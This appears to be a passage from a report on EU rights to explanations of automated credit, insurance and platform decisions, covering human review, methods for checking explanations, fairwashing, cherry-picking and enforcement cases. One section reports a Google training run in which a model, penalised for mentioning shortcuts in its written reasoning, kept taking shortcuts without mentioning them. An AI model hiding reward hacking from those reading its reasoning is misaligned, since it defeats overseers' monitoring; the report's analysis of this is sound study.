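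To find out whether staff meaningfully review a computer's proposals, an investigator would need to know who reviews them, how long they spend on each, what other information they see, and whether they may overrule the computer. The share of proposals that staff change is ambiguous evidence, because an officer who approves 99 out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or may be checking carefully and finding that the software is usually right.

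Timing sometimes shows whether a person reviewed a decision. In the KSV1870 case the authority reasoned that nobody could check an application, query a database, decide and write a rejection within a minute. The supplier had also described the process as automatic and said that it received up to 10,000 applications a month, which would leave one employee working 160 hours a month less than a minute for each. Auditors could record such evidence more often, for instance by noting how quickly a website produces a quote. But a fast quote shows only that nobody reviewed the price before the customer saw it, and someone may still review it before the policy begins.

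Courts can demand more evidence than auditors, and they sometimes reject a company's claim that humans reviewed its decisions. When Uber drivers asked about decisions on their accounts, the company argued that its staff had been involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", as the EU agency Eurofound reported in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the information. It found that Uber had wrongly refused three of the four plaintiffs but that the evidence was insufficient for the fourth, the law firm BDK Advokati explains in *Uber judgment*.

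### Refusals that may still be lawful

An insurer can still argue that a price is not a significant decision. In the cases brought by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola, the Amsterdam court counted the automatic calculation of prices among the automated decisions, but those prices affected what drivers earned. A home insurance customer who dislikes a premium can look for another insurer, and may lose only a few euros by staying. The energy supplier's similar argument failed in Austria, but that company had turned the man away completely.

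Companies can also still keep some details secret. The Court of Justice decided who weighs a claim of secrecy but not what the result should be, so authorities in different countries may let companies withhold different details.

Human sign-off is the most important remaining ground for refusing an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling covers a score that one company calculates and another relies on, but many banks and insurers calculate their own scores and have an employee approve the result. The judges' worry about a gap between two companies does not arise there, because the bank or insurer has all the information needed for an explanation. Their broad view of what counts as a decision might still apply if the employee draws strongly on the score. Neither the SCHUFA ruling nor the one in the Austrian phone case settles whether it does, or how much an employee must contribute before a decision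 is no longer solely automated.

European guidelines ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The symbolic reviews in the Uber case don't meet that standard, but many reviews are neither symbolic nor fully independent. For example, a loan officer might read each file for five minutes and have full authority to overrule the software, yet follow it nearly every time because the bank has told staff that the score is reliable. On the narrow reading, an applicant this officer refuses may have no right to know how the score was produced, although the bank would have to explain it if the software had refused the same applicant without an officer.

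## Can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the system?

An outsider can sometimes tell, but rarely from the letter alone. A customer can spot a false statement about their own data, such as a wrong moving date. But they would need other customers' results or access to the system to check whether the company named the factors that drove its decision. The audits of explanation requests had neither. Researchers graded how complete and clear the letters were, but nobody compared a letter with the formula or model behind the decision. The Austrian woman could see that something was wrong because her good credit score did not fit her refusal, but most false explanations would be harder to notice.

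### The same letter from two insurers

Suppose two insurers each charge a base price of €100 a year. The first adds €40 for a city address and €20 for being under 30. The second adds €5 for a city address and €55 for being under 30.

| Customer | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, city | €160 | €160 |
| 30 or over, city | €140 | €105 |
| Under 30, country | €120 | €155 |
| 30 or over, country | €100 | €100 |

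A 25-year-old in the city pays €160 at either insurer, and both can truthfully write "your address and age raised the price". But moving to the countryside would save this customer €40 at the first insurer and only €5 at the second. If the second insurer wrote that the address was the main reason, its letter would be false but just as readable. A full breakdown would not reveal the falsehood either, because the second insurer could copy the first one's figures, which add up to the same €160 (100 + 40 + 20).

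A second customer's price can distinguish the two insurers, but only if that customer is well chosen. A 50-year-old in the city pays €140 at one and €105 at the other, while a 50-year-old in the country pays €100 at both. The most useful comparison is with someone who differs in only one factor, and such people are hard to find when a price depends on a dozen factors. Dexe and colleagues had one customer per insurer, so they could not have made this comparison.

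The list of other people's scores that the expert in the Austrian case wanted would have allowed this kind of check.

### What one refused person can detect

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved a more general version of this point. They imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he instead gives a reason that the person is likely to accept.

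A lender could do the same with software. It uses a model that relies on a forbidden fact, such as age, to refuse an applicant. It then looks for a second rule that doesn't use age but would also lead to a refusal, and explains that rule instead. The letter it sends fits the applicant's data and the decision, and doesn't mention age.

Such a rule always exists. An extreme example refuses only people with exactly this applicant's profile and accepts everyone else. More plausible rules are easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted facts would give this applicant the same result. Le Merrer and Trédan also wrote a short procedure for decision trees, which are models that reach a decision through a series of questions. The procedure deletes every question about a forbidden fact and keeps the branch this applicant followed, leaving what looks like an ordinary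 decision tree.

Their proof assumes that the company describes the person correctly, which some companies fail to do. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to collect TikTok's explanations for its video recommendations. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to that account with "You commented on similar videos". A single user can catch this kind of error from memory, but could not tell if TikTok cited a comment they had made when something else had determined the recommendation.

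Comparing decisions about more than one person can reveal contradictions. If a bouncer refuses someone for wearing white shoes and then lets in another person in white shoes, the first person has grounds to doubt the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for a stricter contradiction, in which two people match on every permitted fact but get different results. A rule that used only permitted facts would give both people the same result. They proved that at least one possible pair of this kind exists for every system that secretly relies on a forbidden fact, although finding it may take a very long search.

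The number of cases needed to find a contradiction depends on how often the stated reason fails. Suppose a lender says it refused someone for changing jobs in the past year, but it accepts 10% of comparable applicants who did the same. The chance of finding no accepted applicant among *n* of them is 0.9ⁿ. This is just under 10% for 22 cases, which therefore give about a 90% chance of finding a contradiction. If the lender accepts only 1% of such applicants, the same chance requires about 230 cases.

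To see how common contradictions might be, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They chose four facts that a lender might want to hide using: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced customers' values for all four with another customer's and left everything else unchanged. The credit rating changed in 4.25% of cases. At that rate, a tester would need about 106 pairs of original and altered profiles for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction, although the paper gives 160. When they swapped only sex and personal status, the rating changed in 0.27% of cases, so a tester would need about 1,700 pairs.

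Strong discrimination is much easier to find. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants from a favoured group, and anyone it accepts from a second group would also be accepted as a member of the favoured group. If α is the second group's acceptance rate divided by the favoured group's, the two members of a matched pair get different results with probability 0.6 × (1 − α). When α is 0.1, this probability is 54%, and testing three pairs gives a 90% chance of finding a contradiction. When α is 0.98, the probability is 1.2%, and the tester needs about 190 pairs for the same chance.

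Anyone can test an online insurance quote form by entering invented details, but people cannot send a bank a hundred invented mortgage applications. A company can also limit how many queries it accepts. A test that finds nothing proves little, because the tester may have missed the right pair of inputs.

Vague letters are a bigger problem for this method. Le Merrer and Trédan treat an explanation as a rule that must hold for everyone it describes, but few letters in the audits stated anything that definite. A lender that writes "We consider how long you have been in your job" can accept any number of recent job-changers without contradicting itself. Listing factors gives outsiders nothing to refute unless the company also says which way each factor counts and how much.

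### Facebook's explanations, checked against the truth

Researchers can test an explanation directly if they know the true reasons for a decision. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested the "Why am I seeing this?" button that Facebook had added to its adverts. They bought adverts, chose which kinds of people should see them, and compared Facebook's explanations with their own choices.

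The researchers ran 135 advertising campaigns and collected the explanations through a browser extension that 35 colleagues and relatives had installed. Of these campaigns, 96 reached at least one of the volunteers and produced 254 explanations.

In 79 campaigns the researchers required people to have two or three characteristics at once, but Facebook's explanations never named more than one. In 23 campaigns, two characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests. All 52 explanations from these campaigns named the more common one. For example, when an advert targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook named only video games.

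That explanation was true but incomplete, and advertisers could exploit the pattern in what it left out. An advertiser who wanted to hide that they had targeted a sensitive characteristic could add a very common one of the same type, and Facebook would probably name the common one instead. When advertisers used data from outside companies, Facebook named the company that supplied the data but not the characteristic, such as the person's income level.

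Facebook also suggested reasons that did not exist. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, but every explanation said that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place, which was always where the user was at the time. Andreou and colleagues called these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had said only that there "may be other reasons". They suspected that Facebook's software filled in the user's location automatically, and did not think Facebook was doing this on purpose.

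This study is the closest field test of whether companies' explanations are faithful, and it shows that a large company's explanations were systematically incomplete. It does not show how often ordinary adverts had misleading explanations, because the researchers designed their campaigns to reveal particular faults. They also knew only the advertiser's part in determining who saw each advert. Facebook's own software and an auction among advertisers also played a part, which the researchers left for future work. Facebook generated these explanations automatically for everyone, whereas a refused borrower who asks for an explanation gets a letter that a person may have written.

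A later study found similar faults after the law had changed. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to tell users the main reasons they were shown each advert. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 of these explanations, seen by users in Germany on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Those on Facebook and Instagram were fairly detailed and consistent. YouTube's were mostly generic, and when the researchers ran their own campaigns there, some of the criteria they had set were missing from the explanations.

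They also compared these notices with the public records of adverts that the same law requires. Google's public records lacked 46.5% of the targeting criteria that users saw in the notices, and X's lacked 28.9%. Anyone can find such a discrepancy without seeing the system, but it doesn't show which source is right. X users can also check a third source, their downloadable personal data, which includes the adverts they saw and the targeting options, according to AI Forensics' *How 𝕏 Lets Brands Target Your Sensitive Data*.

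Tests of this kind go out of date. In early 2025, researchers repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations and reported that the findings were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Audits of a lender that retrains its model every few months would have the same problem.

### Honest methods that disagree

A company with a complicated model may send a false explanation without meaning to. It probably relies on a post-hoc method, and different ones can give contradictory explanations of the same decision.

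*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies four common explanation methods to a neural network's prediction that a person had diabetes. One method ranked a measure of family history as the most important factor. SHAP, the method that assigns each fact a positive or negative number, ranked blood sugar first and showed body mass index counting against the diagnosis. The other two showed body mass index counting in favour of it. A patient who got only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

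Many post-hoc methods vary the facts about a person and record how the model's output changes. The methods differ in how they do this, and some of the resulting profiles describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's outputs for these profiles can therefore affect the explanation a real person receives.

Rawal and colleagues proposed a check that uses only real cases. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that income and debt mattered most. The checker finds the past applicants with the most similar income and debt, and sees whether the model made the same decision for them. If it did, the explanation scores well. If applicants with similar incomes and debts got very different results, something else probably affected the decisions.

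In their tests, this check caught a known kind of manipulation every time. But a factor can predict a decision without the model using it. If people in one postcode tend to have low incomes, postcode may score well on the check even though the model uses only income. The check also needs many other people's data and results, which a refused applicant does not have.

### Explanations chosen to look good

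Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. State and colleagues discuss how a controller's interests can differ from those of the person who asks. They quote a model letter from European guidelines in which a lender assures the applicant that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair and unbiased, but the applicant has no way to check this.

In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described a form of manipulation they called fairwashing. Many points tables may mimic a lender's complex model about equally well, but some look fairer than others. The lender can pick one that is accurate enough and leaves out factors that would make the model look unfair.

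In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to make the explanation methods SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case. Both methods test the model on artificially altered people, who often look different from real ones. A dishonest lender can therefore build a model that discriminates when it assesses realistic applicants but applies a harmless rule to the artificial ones. The explanations then describe the harmless rule.

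Sebastian Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that post-hoc explanations do not achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts, where the company and the recipient want different things. This is often the case when someone asks for an explanation after a refusal.

Later work has produced partial defences. An auditor can check whether a simplified table mimics the model equally well for different groups, such as men and women. A large gap is suspicious, but simplifications made in good faith also have gaps. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even if everyone can see the model's decisions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It summarises the theory as placing a limit on what such explanations can guarantee, though auditors can still learn something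 from them.

A company can also mislead people with statements that are all true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what would have changed their result. In their opening example, a lender refuses a woman a loan and tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two years longer. This is true, but the lender does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

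An auditor could ask the lender to state how it chooses among the true explanations and then check whether it followed its rule. But the lender can choose a convenient rule afterwards. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would accept her if she earned €28,000 and were a man, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. The lender could use either of two standard rules to choose between these options. If it promises the fewest changes, it should send the first, which changes two facts rather than three. If it promises the smallest overall change, it can put all the facts on a common scale and measure the distance to each option. The distances are 1.044 for the first and 1.025 for the second, so it should send the second, which doesn't mention sex.

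Hinns and colleagues then tested how well an auditor with the full code could detect this. They used a standard dataset and a program that searches randomly for explanations. In one test, the provider secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to minimise the number of changes. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in the first 100, eight explanations broke the stated rule.

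A larger test compared 100 pairs of runs, one restricted to non-sensitive facts and the other unrestricted. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the honest ones by the usual measure of quality. The program's random variation was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking. An auditor who can rerun the program can confirm that it could have produced a given explanation, but cannot rule out that the company tried other settings and discarded the results.

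People who pool their letters without seeing the model are in an even weaker position. Hinns and colleagues considered this case and judged it infeasible, in almost all realistic conditions, to detect whether a company had passed over a better explanation. That is harder to show than that a stated reason is false, and a group could still find a contradiction like the one in the white-shoes example.

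### When a language model gives its own reasons

A lender could also have a language model assess an application and explain its decision. The explanation would probably read better than any letter in the audits. But the model generates it in much the same way as any other answer, with no guarantee that it describes what determined the decision.

Google measured this problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour, such as taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved. But the share of shortcuts the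 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The model was doing training tasks rather than deciding on loans, so these percentages do not apply to credit decisions, but the mechanism might. If a bank trains its model to write reasons that its lawyers approve of, and penalizes it for mentioning a postcode, the model may learn to stop using postcodes, or only to stop mentioning them. The letters would look the same in either case, and an access audit would grade them higher than before.

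An outsider with permission to run a bank's model could test whether its written reasons omit factors that affect its decisions. The tester would change only the postcode in a set of applications. If the decisions change but the written reasons never mention the postcode, the reasons are not faithful. The tester does not need to understand how the model works inside.

### What simple rules and inspections can settle

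Much of this difficulty disappears when the scoring rule is simple. An insurer that adds fixed amounts for address and age can list those amounts in its letter, which then explains the price exactly. It needs no post-hoc method, so conflicts between such methods don't arise. Most of the home insurance prices in the audits probably came from such formulas. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have also long used simple scorecards, though out of habit, since neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act limits how complex a model may be.

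A company that uses a simple rule can explain its decisions exactly, but it can still send a false explanation. The second insurer could give the first one's figures as its own. A simple rule does make such a lie easier to expose. In the two-insurer example, the prices charged to three well-chosen customers are enough to work out the three unknown amounts, which are the base price and the two additions. At the first insurer, the prices of €160, €140 and €120 in the table are only possible with a base of €100 and additions of €40 and €20. An official with the insurer's price list could check the explanation without using any customers' prices.

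A company's claim to use a simple rule can also be tested, because simple rules cannot produce every pattern of decisions. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a system that accepts people of one sex only if they earn more than €50,000, and people of the other only if they earn less. No scorecard that adds up points for income and sex can produce this pattern. If a lender claims to use such a scorecard but its explanations imply this pattern, the lender is not using that scorecard.

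Some simple rules contain a complicated part. An insurer's points table may include a credit score bought from an agency. The insurer can state exactly how many euros the score added to the price, but the customer has to ask the agency how it calculated the score. The agency may use a model that nobody can summarise exactly.

For complex models, inspection is the better way to check an explanation. Data protection authorities and courts can demand material that customers never see. An inspector who can run the model can change one fact at a time and check whether an alternative stated in the explanation would have changed the result. They can also swap the sex or age in thousands of applications, so they don't have to search for enough matched pairs. They should first confirm that they have the right model, for instance by checking whether it reproduces the company's past decisions on old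 applications.

Inspection works best on definite claims, such as "You would have been accepted with an income of €30,000", which is either true or false of the model. "Your income was the main reason" is harder to check because it depends on what "main" means, and an inspector using the four methods in the diabetes example would get more than one answer. Inspectors also cannot rule out that a company chose the most flattering of several true explanations. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to specify the method in advance for each industry, including the random settings, to give companies less choice. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped for cryptographic proofs that would let customers verify an explanation without seeing the model, but knew of no such system when they wrote.

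Inspecting the software is not enough if an employee also had real influence over the decision. A bank may correctly explain how its model produced a low score, even though the loan officer refused the applicant for some other reason. The explanation is then true to the model but not to the decision, and an inspector would have to question the officer.

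## Do complaints, fines and court orders produce better explanations?

Complaints, fines and court orders have made some companies explain more, but the people who started the cases often gained little. The clearest improvements are in companies' procedures and published scoring rules, which mainly help later customers. It is unclear how far these improvements extend to companies that no authority has investigated. None of the auditors sent explanation requests to a company both before and after a fine.

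### Winning the case without getting the reasons

CaixaBank Payments & Consumer, a subsidiary of the Spanish bank CaixaBank, refused a man the credit cards he had applied for through several shops. It told him that it had decided against them based on a detailed study of his data. He asked for the data behind this decision, got a reply he considered incomplete, and complained to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD.

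The authority upheld his complaint in February 2022, according to the AEPD's later decision on his appeal, *Recurso de Reposición Nº EXP202103013*. The company asked for more time and then sent a second reply. He objected to that one too, and the authority agreed with him. It found that the company should have told him which factors it had considered and how much each counted overall, so that he could contest the refusal.

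By then CaixaBank Payments said it had deleted the data. Spanish companies must block such data before deleting it, which means keeping it available only to authorities and courts, and this company apparently had not done so. But the automated decision dated from March 2019, and the authority thought the breach was probably too old to punish, so it dismissed the appeal. The man had been right both times, but the procedure ended without an explanation of why he couldn't have the cards.

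Delay harms requests for an explanation more than requests for a copy of personal data. A shop can usually still send a customer's order history three years after the request. But to explain a refusal from 2019, a bank needs the applicant's data as it was in 2019 and, if the bank has since changed its model, the old model too. If the bank routinely deletes both, an explanation can become impossible even if the bank never refuses to give one.

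The same authority fined the same company three million euros in October 2021, as GDPR Enforcement Tracker records. That fine concerned consent rather than explanations. According to EDPB's *AEPD fine of EUR 3,000,000 to CAIXABANK PAYMENTS & CONSUMER*, the company had profiled people for commercial purposes without specific and informed consent.

Drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam had a stronger tool, a court order with daily penalties. Uber had told some of them that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and they lost much of their income, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of one of the rulings. These drivers asked Uber for their data and the logic behind the decision.

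In 2021, the first court to hear the case found that Uber's deactivations were not fully automated, so the duty to explain their logic did not apply. It gave two drivers access to the personal data behind their deactivation so they could check it, but decided that Uber's messages had already told the other drivers enough. These details come from *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of more than 70 cases. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to give drivers the "main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision", according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021).

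On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests in three rulings, which *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses together. According to WageIndicator, besides the deactivations, the rulings dealt with how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings, and with Ola's fraud score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides.

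Even then, Uber did not give two of the drivers what the ruling required. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, Eurofound reports. At that rate, 584,000 euros corresponds to 146 days of non-compliance. The money was for the drivers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). After more than two years in court, they still lacked the information they had sued for.

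The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber over automated suspensions that took place between 2018 and 2022, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Uber disputes the finding that software alone permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Most of that conduct came before the 2023 rulings, so the fine is weak evidence of whether those rulings changed anything. In 2026 a foundation brought a class action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, claiming that Uber still sets pay and allocates rides by unlawful automated decisions.

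A person who does get the reasons can learn something important. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused his loan application. He found out that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A lender choosing among several true explanations would prefer to leave out a fact like this.

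### What changes inside a fined company

A fine goes to the state and does not by itself get the customer an explanation. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, a summary of the Berlin case, notes that the bank's refusal to explain made it difficult for the customer to challenge the decision. The summary does not mention whether he learned the reasons.

The 300,000 euro fine made up more than half of the 549,410 euros in fines that the Berlin authority imposed on private organisations in 2023, by its own account (BlnBDI, 2024). The city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

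The Hamburg case is better evidence that enforcement changes how companies behave. A company had used software that refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and it had not adequately explained why. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI), says that the company made considerable efforts to improve how it handles requests for explanations. The authority therefore reduced the fine substantially, to 492,000 euros, and the company accepted it.

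The company made these efforts while the authority was still investigating, so the investigation and the prospect of a fine probably prompted them more than paying the fine did. The authority described the efforts but did not publish any of the company's new letters, so it is unclear whether customers now get a clear account of why the software refused them or just a faster reply with a better list of factors.

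Hamburg's authority also punished much the same conduct as Berlin's had more than two years earlier. Its announcement gives no dates for the refusals, so they may have happened before the Berlin fine, and we can't conclude that other companies ignored that fine.

Authorities can also act when nobody has requested an explanation. In March 2022 Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna about 750,000 euros for several failures to inform people properly, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. Klarna's privacy notice had listed the types of information that its automated credit decisions used, but not the circumstances that could decide a refusal. The authority wanted a fuller notice, which would inform everyone who reads it, though probably few applicants do.

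Until 2022, even a successful complaint did not entitle people to much detail. In the cases that the Future of Privacy Forum surveyed, authorities expected an individual but high-level explanation, which had to name the categories of data that were crucial to the decision, or any circumstances that always led to a refusal. They never demanded a mathematical explanation or access to the algorithm. Some authorities have since asked for more detail. Spain's did so with CaixaBank Payments, and Austria's with KSV1870.

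### SCHUFA publishes its scoring table

SCHUFA, the German credit agency that lost in the Court of Justice in 2023, has changed its practice more visibly than any other company in these disputes. It says it holds data on about 68 million people, so its changes affect far more people than a better explanation from one bank would.

Part of the change came in October 2022, 14 months before the Court of Justice's ruling, when SCHUFA launched an online score simulator as part of a campaign to improve its image. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) judged the simulator superficial. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg describes it as a consequence of the ruling, despite the dates. The lawsuit was already under way in 2022, so it may have contributed to the launch, as may years of bad press.

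Until 2026, the main score SCHUFA gave consumers was different from the one it showed to businesses, according to a Handelsblatt article republished by BIIA, a business information association. A consumer could therefore have received a complete and accurate explanation of a score that no lender had used.

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score for both groups. Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports that SCHUFA disclosed the criteria and enabled people to calculate their own result. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the earlier method used 250 criteria. The new one awards points on twelve, and SCHUFA says they do not include age, origin, sex or name, the consumer finance site Biallo (2026) reports. SCHUFA made its scoring easier to explain by replacing a complicated method with a simple one. AlgoSoc had suggested that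 a strict duty to verify explanations might have this effect, but SCHUFA's reasons are not clear enough to credit the law alone.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people who asked why their rating had fallen received only general information, and others received no reply. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available savings and no debts had a score of 695 and felt that it harmed him. vzbv selected particularly striking cases and says they can't show how common such problems are.

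Many of these people knew what counted against them because SCHUFA had disclosed the criteria. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another objected that holding a credit card for a long time earns points, which he thought rewarded living on credit. They mainly complained that the criteria were unfair, and a better explanation would not change that.

Other complaints show what the table leaves out. It explains a person's new score but not why a rating of "excellent" under 250 criteria became "acceptable" under twelve. It also doesn't show how a particular lender uses the score. A 22-year-old complained that the system penalised him for his age. Age is not a criterion, but young people have had less time to build a long history at one address or with one bank, so a list of criteria can be accurate without showing the effect of age.

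The new information gave one person enough to contest his score, as the law intends. He thought SCHUFA had the wrong figure for how long he had lived at his address, and asked it to correct this. SCHUFA did not tell him where its figure came from, and wanted an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for.

### Years per case, and few cases

The table shows how long people waited in five disputes over explanations. The starting points differ because the public records begin at different stages.

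| Case | From | To | Time | What the person had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaixaBank Payments | Refusal, March 2019 | Authority upholds complaint, February 2022 | 2 years 11 months | An incomplete reply |
| Uber deactivations | First ruling, by April 2021 | Penalty for non-compliance, October 2023 | At least 2 years 5 months | Money, but not the required information |
| OQ and SCHUFA | Complaint, 2018 | Court of Justice ruling, December 2023 | About 5 years | A ruling that her German court still had to apply |
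| CK and Dun & Bradstreet | Austrian ruling in her favour, October 2019 | Court of Justice ruling, February 2025 | 5 years 4 months | A ruling that the Vienna court still had to apply |
| KSV1870 | Request to the energy supplier, December 2023 | Order to explain, September 2025 | 1 year 9 months | An order against the agency |

These disputes are well known partly because companies fought them hard. Ordinary complaints may end much sooner, for instance when a company sends a proper reply after the authority's first letter. But even the fastest case in the table took far too long to help someone who needs a loan this month.

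Norway's case against the advertising company Xandr took longer than any of these. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020, and the country's data protection authority fined Xandr 8.6 million euros on 2 October 2026, 2,453 days later. Xandr had processed data on users of the dating app Grindr without valid consent, including data that revealed their sexual orientation. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the fine was for this processing, not for Xandr's poor record on access requests.

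The case still shows how slowly enforcement can move. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, identified three gaps in the authority's published chronology, of 935, 422 and 345 days. Together they make up 69% of the whole period, while waiting for Xandr's answers accounts for only 16%. The chronology lists correspondence with Xandr but not internal work, so staff may have been working on the case during the gaps. While the case was open, Xandr deleted records, changed owners and closed part of its business. The authority then reduced the fine because the case had taken so long. Rijo reports that privacy cases across Europe routinely take five to eight years because authorities lack staff, companies appeal and cross-border procedures add steps.

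Fines are also rare. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists about 3,050 in more than eight years, for every kind of GDPR breach. Spain accounts for 1,075 and Germany for 116. The German count is probably far too low, because Hamburg's authority alone closed 15 cases with fines in the first nine months of 2025. Six of those fines were against police officers and other public employees who had looked people up in official databases without a work reason. Only two of the cases the authority describes were against companies that had failed to answer people's requests properly. One was the credit card case, and the other was a 195,000 euro fine on a retailer that had repeatedly been late in responding to people who had received its postal advertising.

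Spain has issued many fines, but they did not help the man CaixaBank Payments had refused, so frequent fines do not guarantee explanations. A low number of fines does not prove that authorities ignore complaints about explanations, because the authorities Custers and Heijne surveyed could name hardly any such complaints. The share of these complaints that end in a fine would be a fair measure, but the totals do not separate them from other complaints.

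### Does the threat reach other companies?

noyb and others who believe in enforcement can point out that authorities have imposed six-figure fines for poor explanations, and that courts have rejected companies' excuses. The company in Hamburg improved its process, and SCHUFA now publishes its criteria. Sceptics can reply that a handful of cases in eight years shows how seldom anyone enforces the right. Both are correct. The cases establish that a company can lose, but a company deciding how much to spend on explanations also cares how likely that is.

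Suppose 200 refused applicants a year ask a lender for the reasons, and a proper individual letter costs 50 euros in staff time. Answering everyone would cost 10,000 euros a year. If the fine for not answering is 300,000 euros, ignoring the requests is cheaper unless the chance of a fine is above about 3.3% a year. These figures are invented, and legal fees and bad publicity would make ignoring people more expensive. But occasional fines, even large ones, may not persuade a company that cares only about cost.

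Orders that benefit only one person add little to this pressure. According to datenschutz notizen, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without his consent. The prohibition covers his data alone, so other customers benefit only if KSV1870 or similar companies choose to apply it more widely.

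Some companies now seem to tell everyone more. CaixaBank explains on its website that online applications for certain products involve automated decisions, and describes, though only in general terms, how it builds the risk profiles behind them. There is no evidence that the refused man's complaint prompted this explanation.

The record supports the view that enforcement improves explanations from companies that an authority or court actually pursues, though often too late to help the person who complained. There is too little evidence to show that the threat of a fine improves other companies' letters. Berlin and Hamburg would be good places to study the effect of fines, because the authorities there presumably have the fined companies' old replies on file. Researchers could recruit recently refused applicants, send the same question again and compare the answers. If the share of replies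 that gave real reasons had risen from 10% to 40%, about 32 old letters and 32 new ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers would also need to test similar companies that had not been fined, since the Court of Justice's rulings of 2023 and 2025 may have improved everyone's letters.

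## What groups of requesters learn that one person cannot

Groups that pooled their replies have found out whose pay fell and who tends to get low credit scores, which the companies had not explained. None of these groups has worked out a company's full decision rule. Pooling has worked best where companies sent detailed records, and it has taken a lot of organised work.

First, many people send the same access request to one organisation. Somebody then collects the replies, converts them to one format and compares the facts about each person or transaction with the result. Suppose a taxi company says it keeps 25% of the fare on average, and three drivers who each do the same number of trips ask for their records.

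| Driver | Typical fare | Driver's pay | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £8.50 | 15% |
| B | £20 | £15.00 | 25% |
| C | £40 | £26.00 | 35% |

The company's statement is true, since 15%, 25% and 35% average 25%. Driver B's records alone would seem to confirm that everyone pays 25%. Together, the three replies show that the company took a bigger share of the more expensive trips, and that it kept £20.50 of the £70 passengers paid, or 29%. They don't show why, because the company might set its share by fare, by distance or by driver, and three rows are too few to tell which.

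### The same letter for every question

A comparison can be useful even if nobody receives any data. Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, describe how two of them and five volunteers sent 106 requests under the law that preceded the GDPR, mostly to Dutch organisations. About 80% of the requests eventually got an answer, but only 22% of the organisations answered every part.

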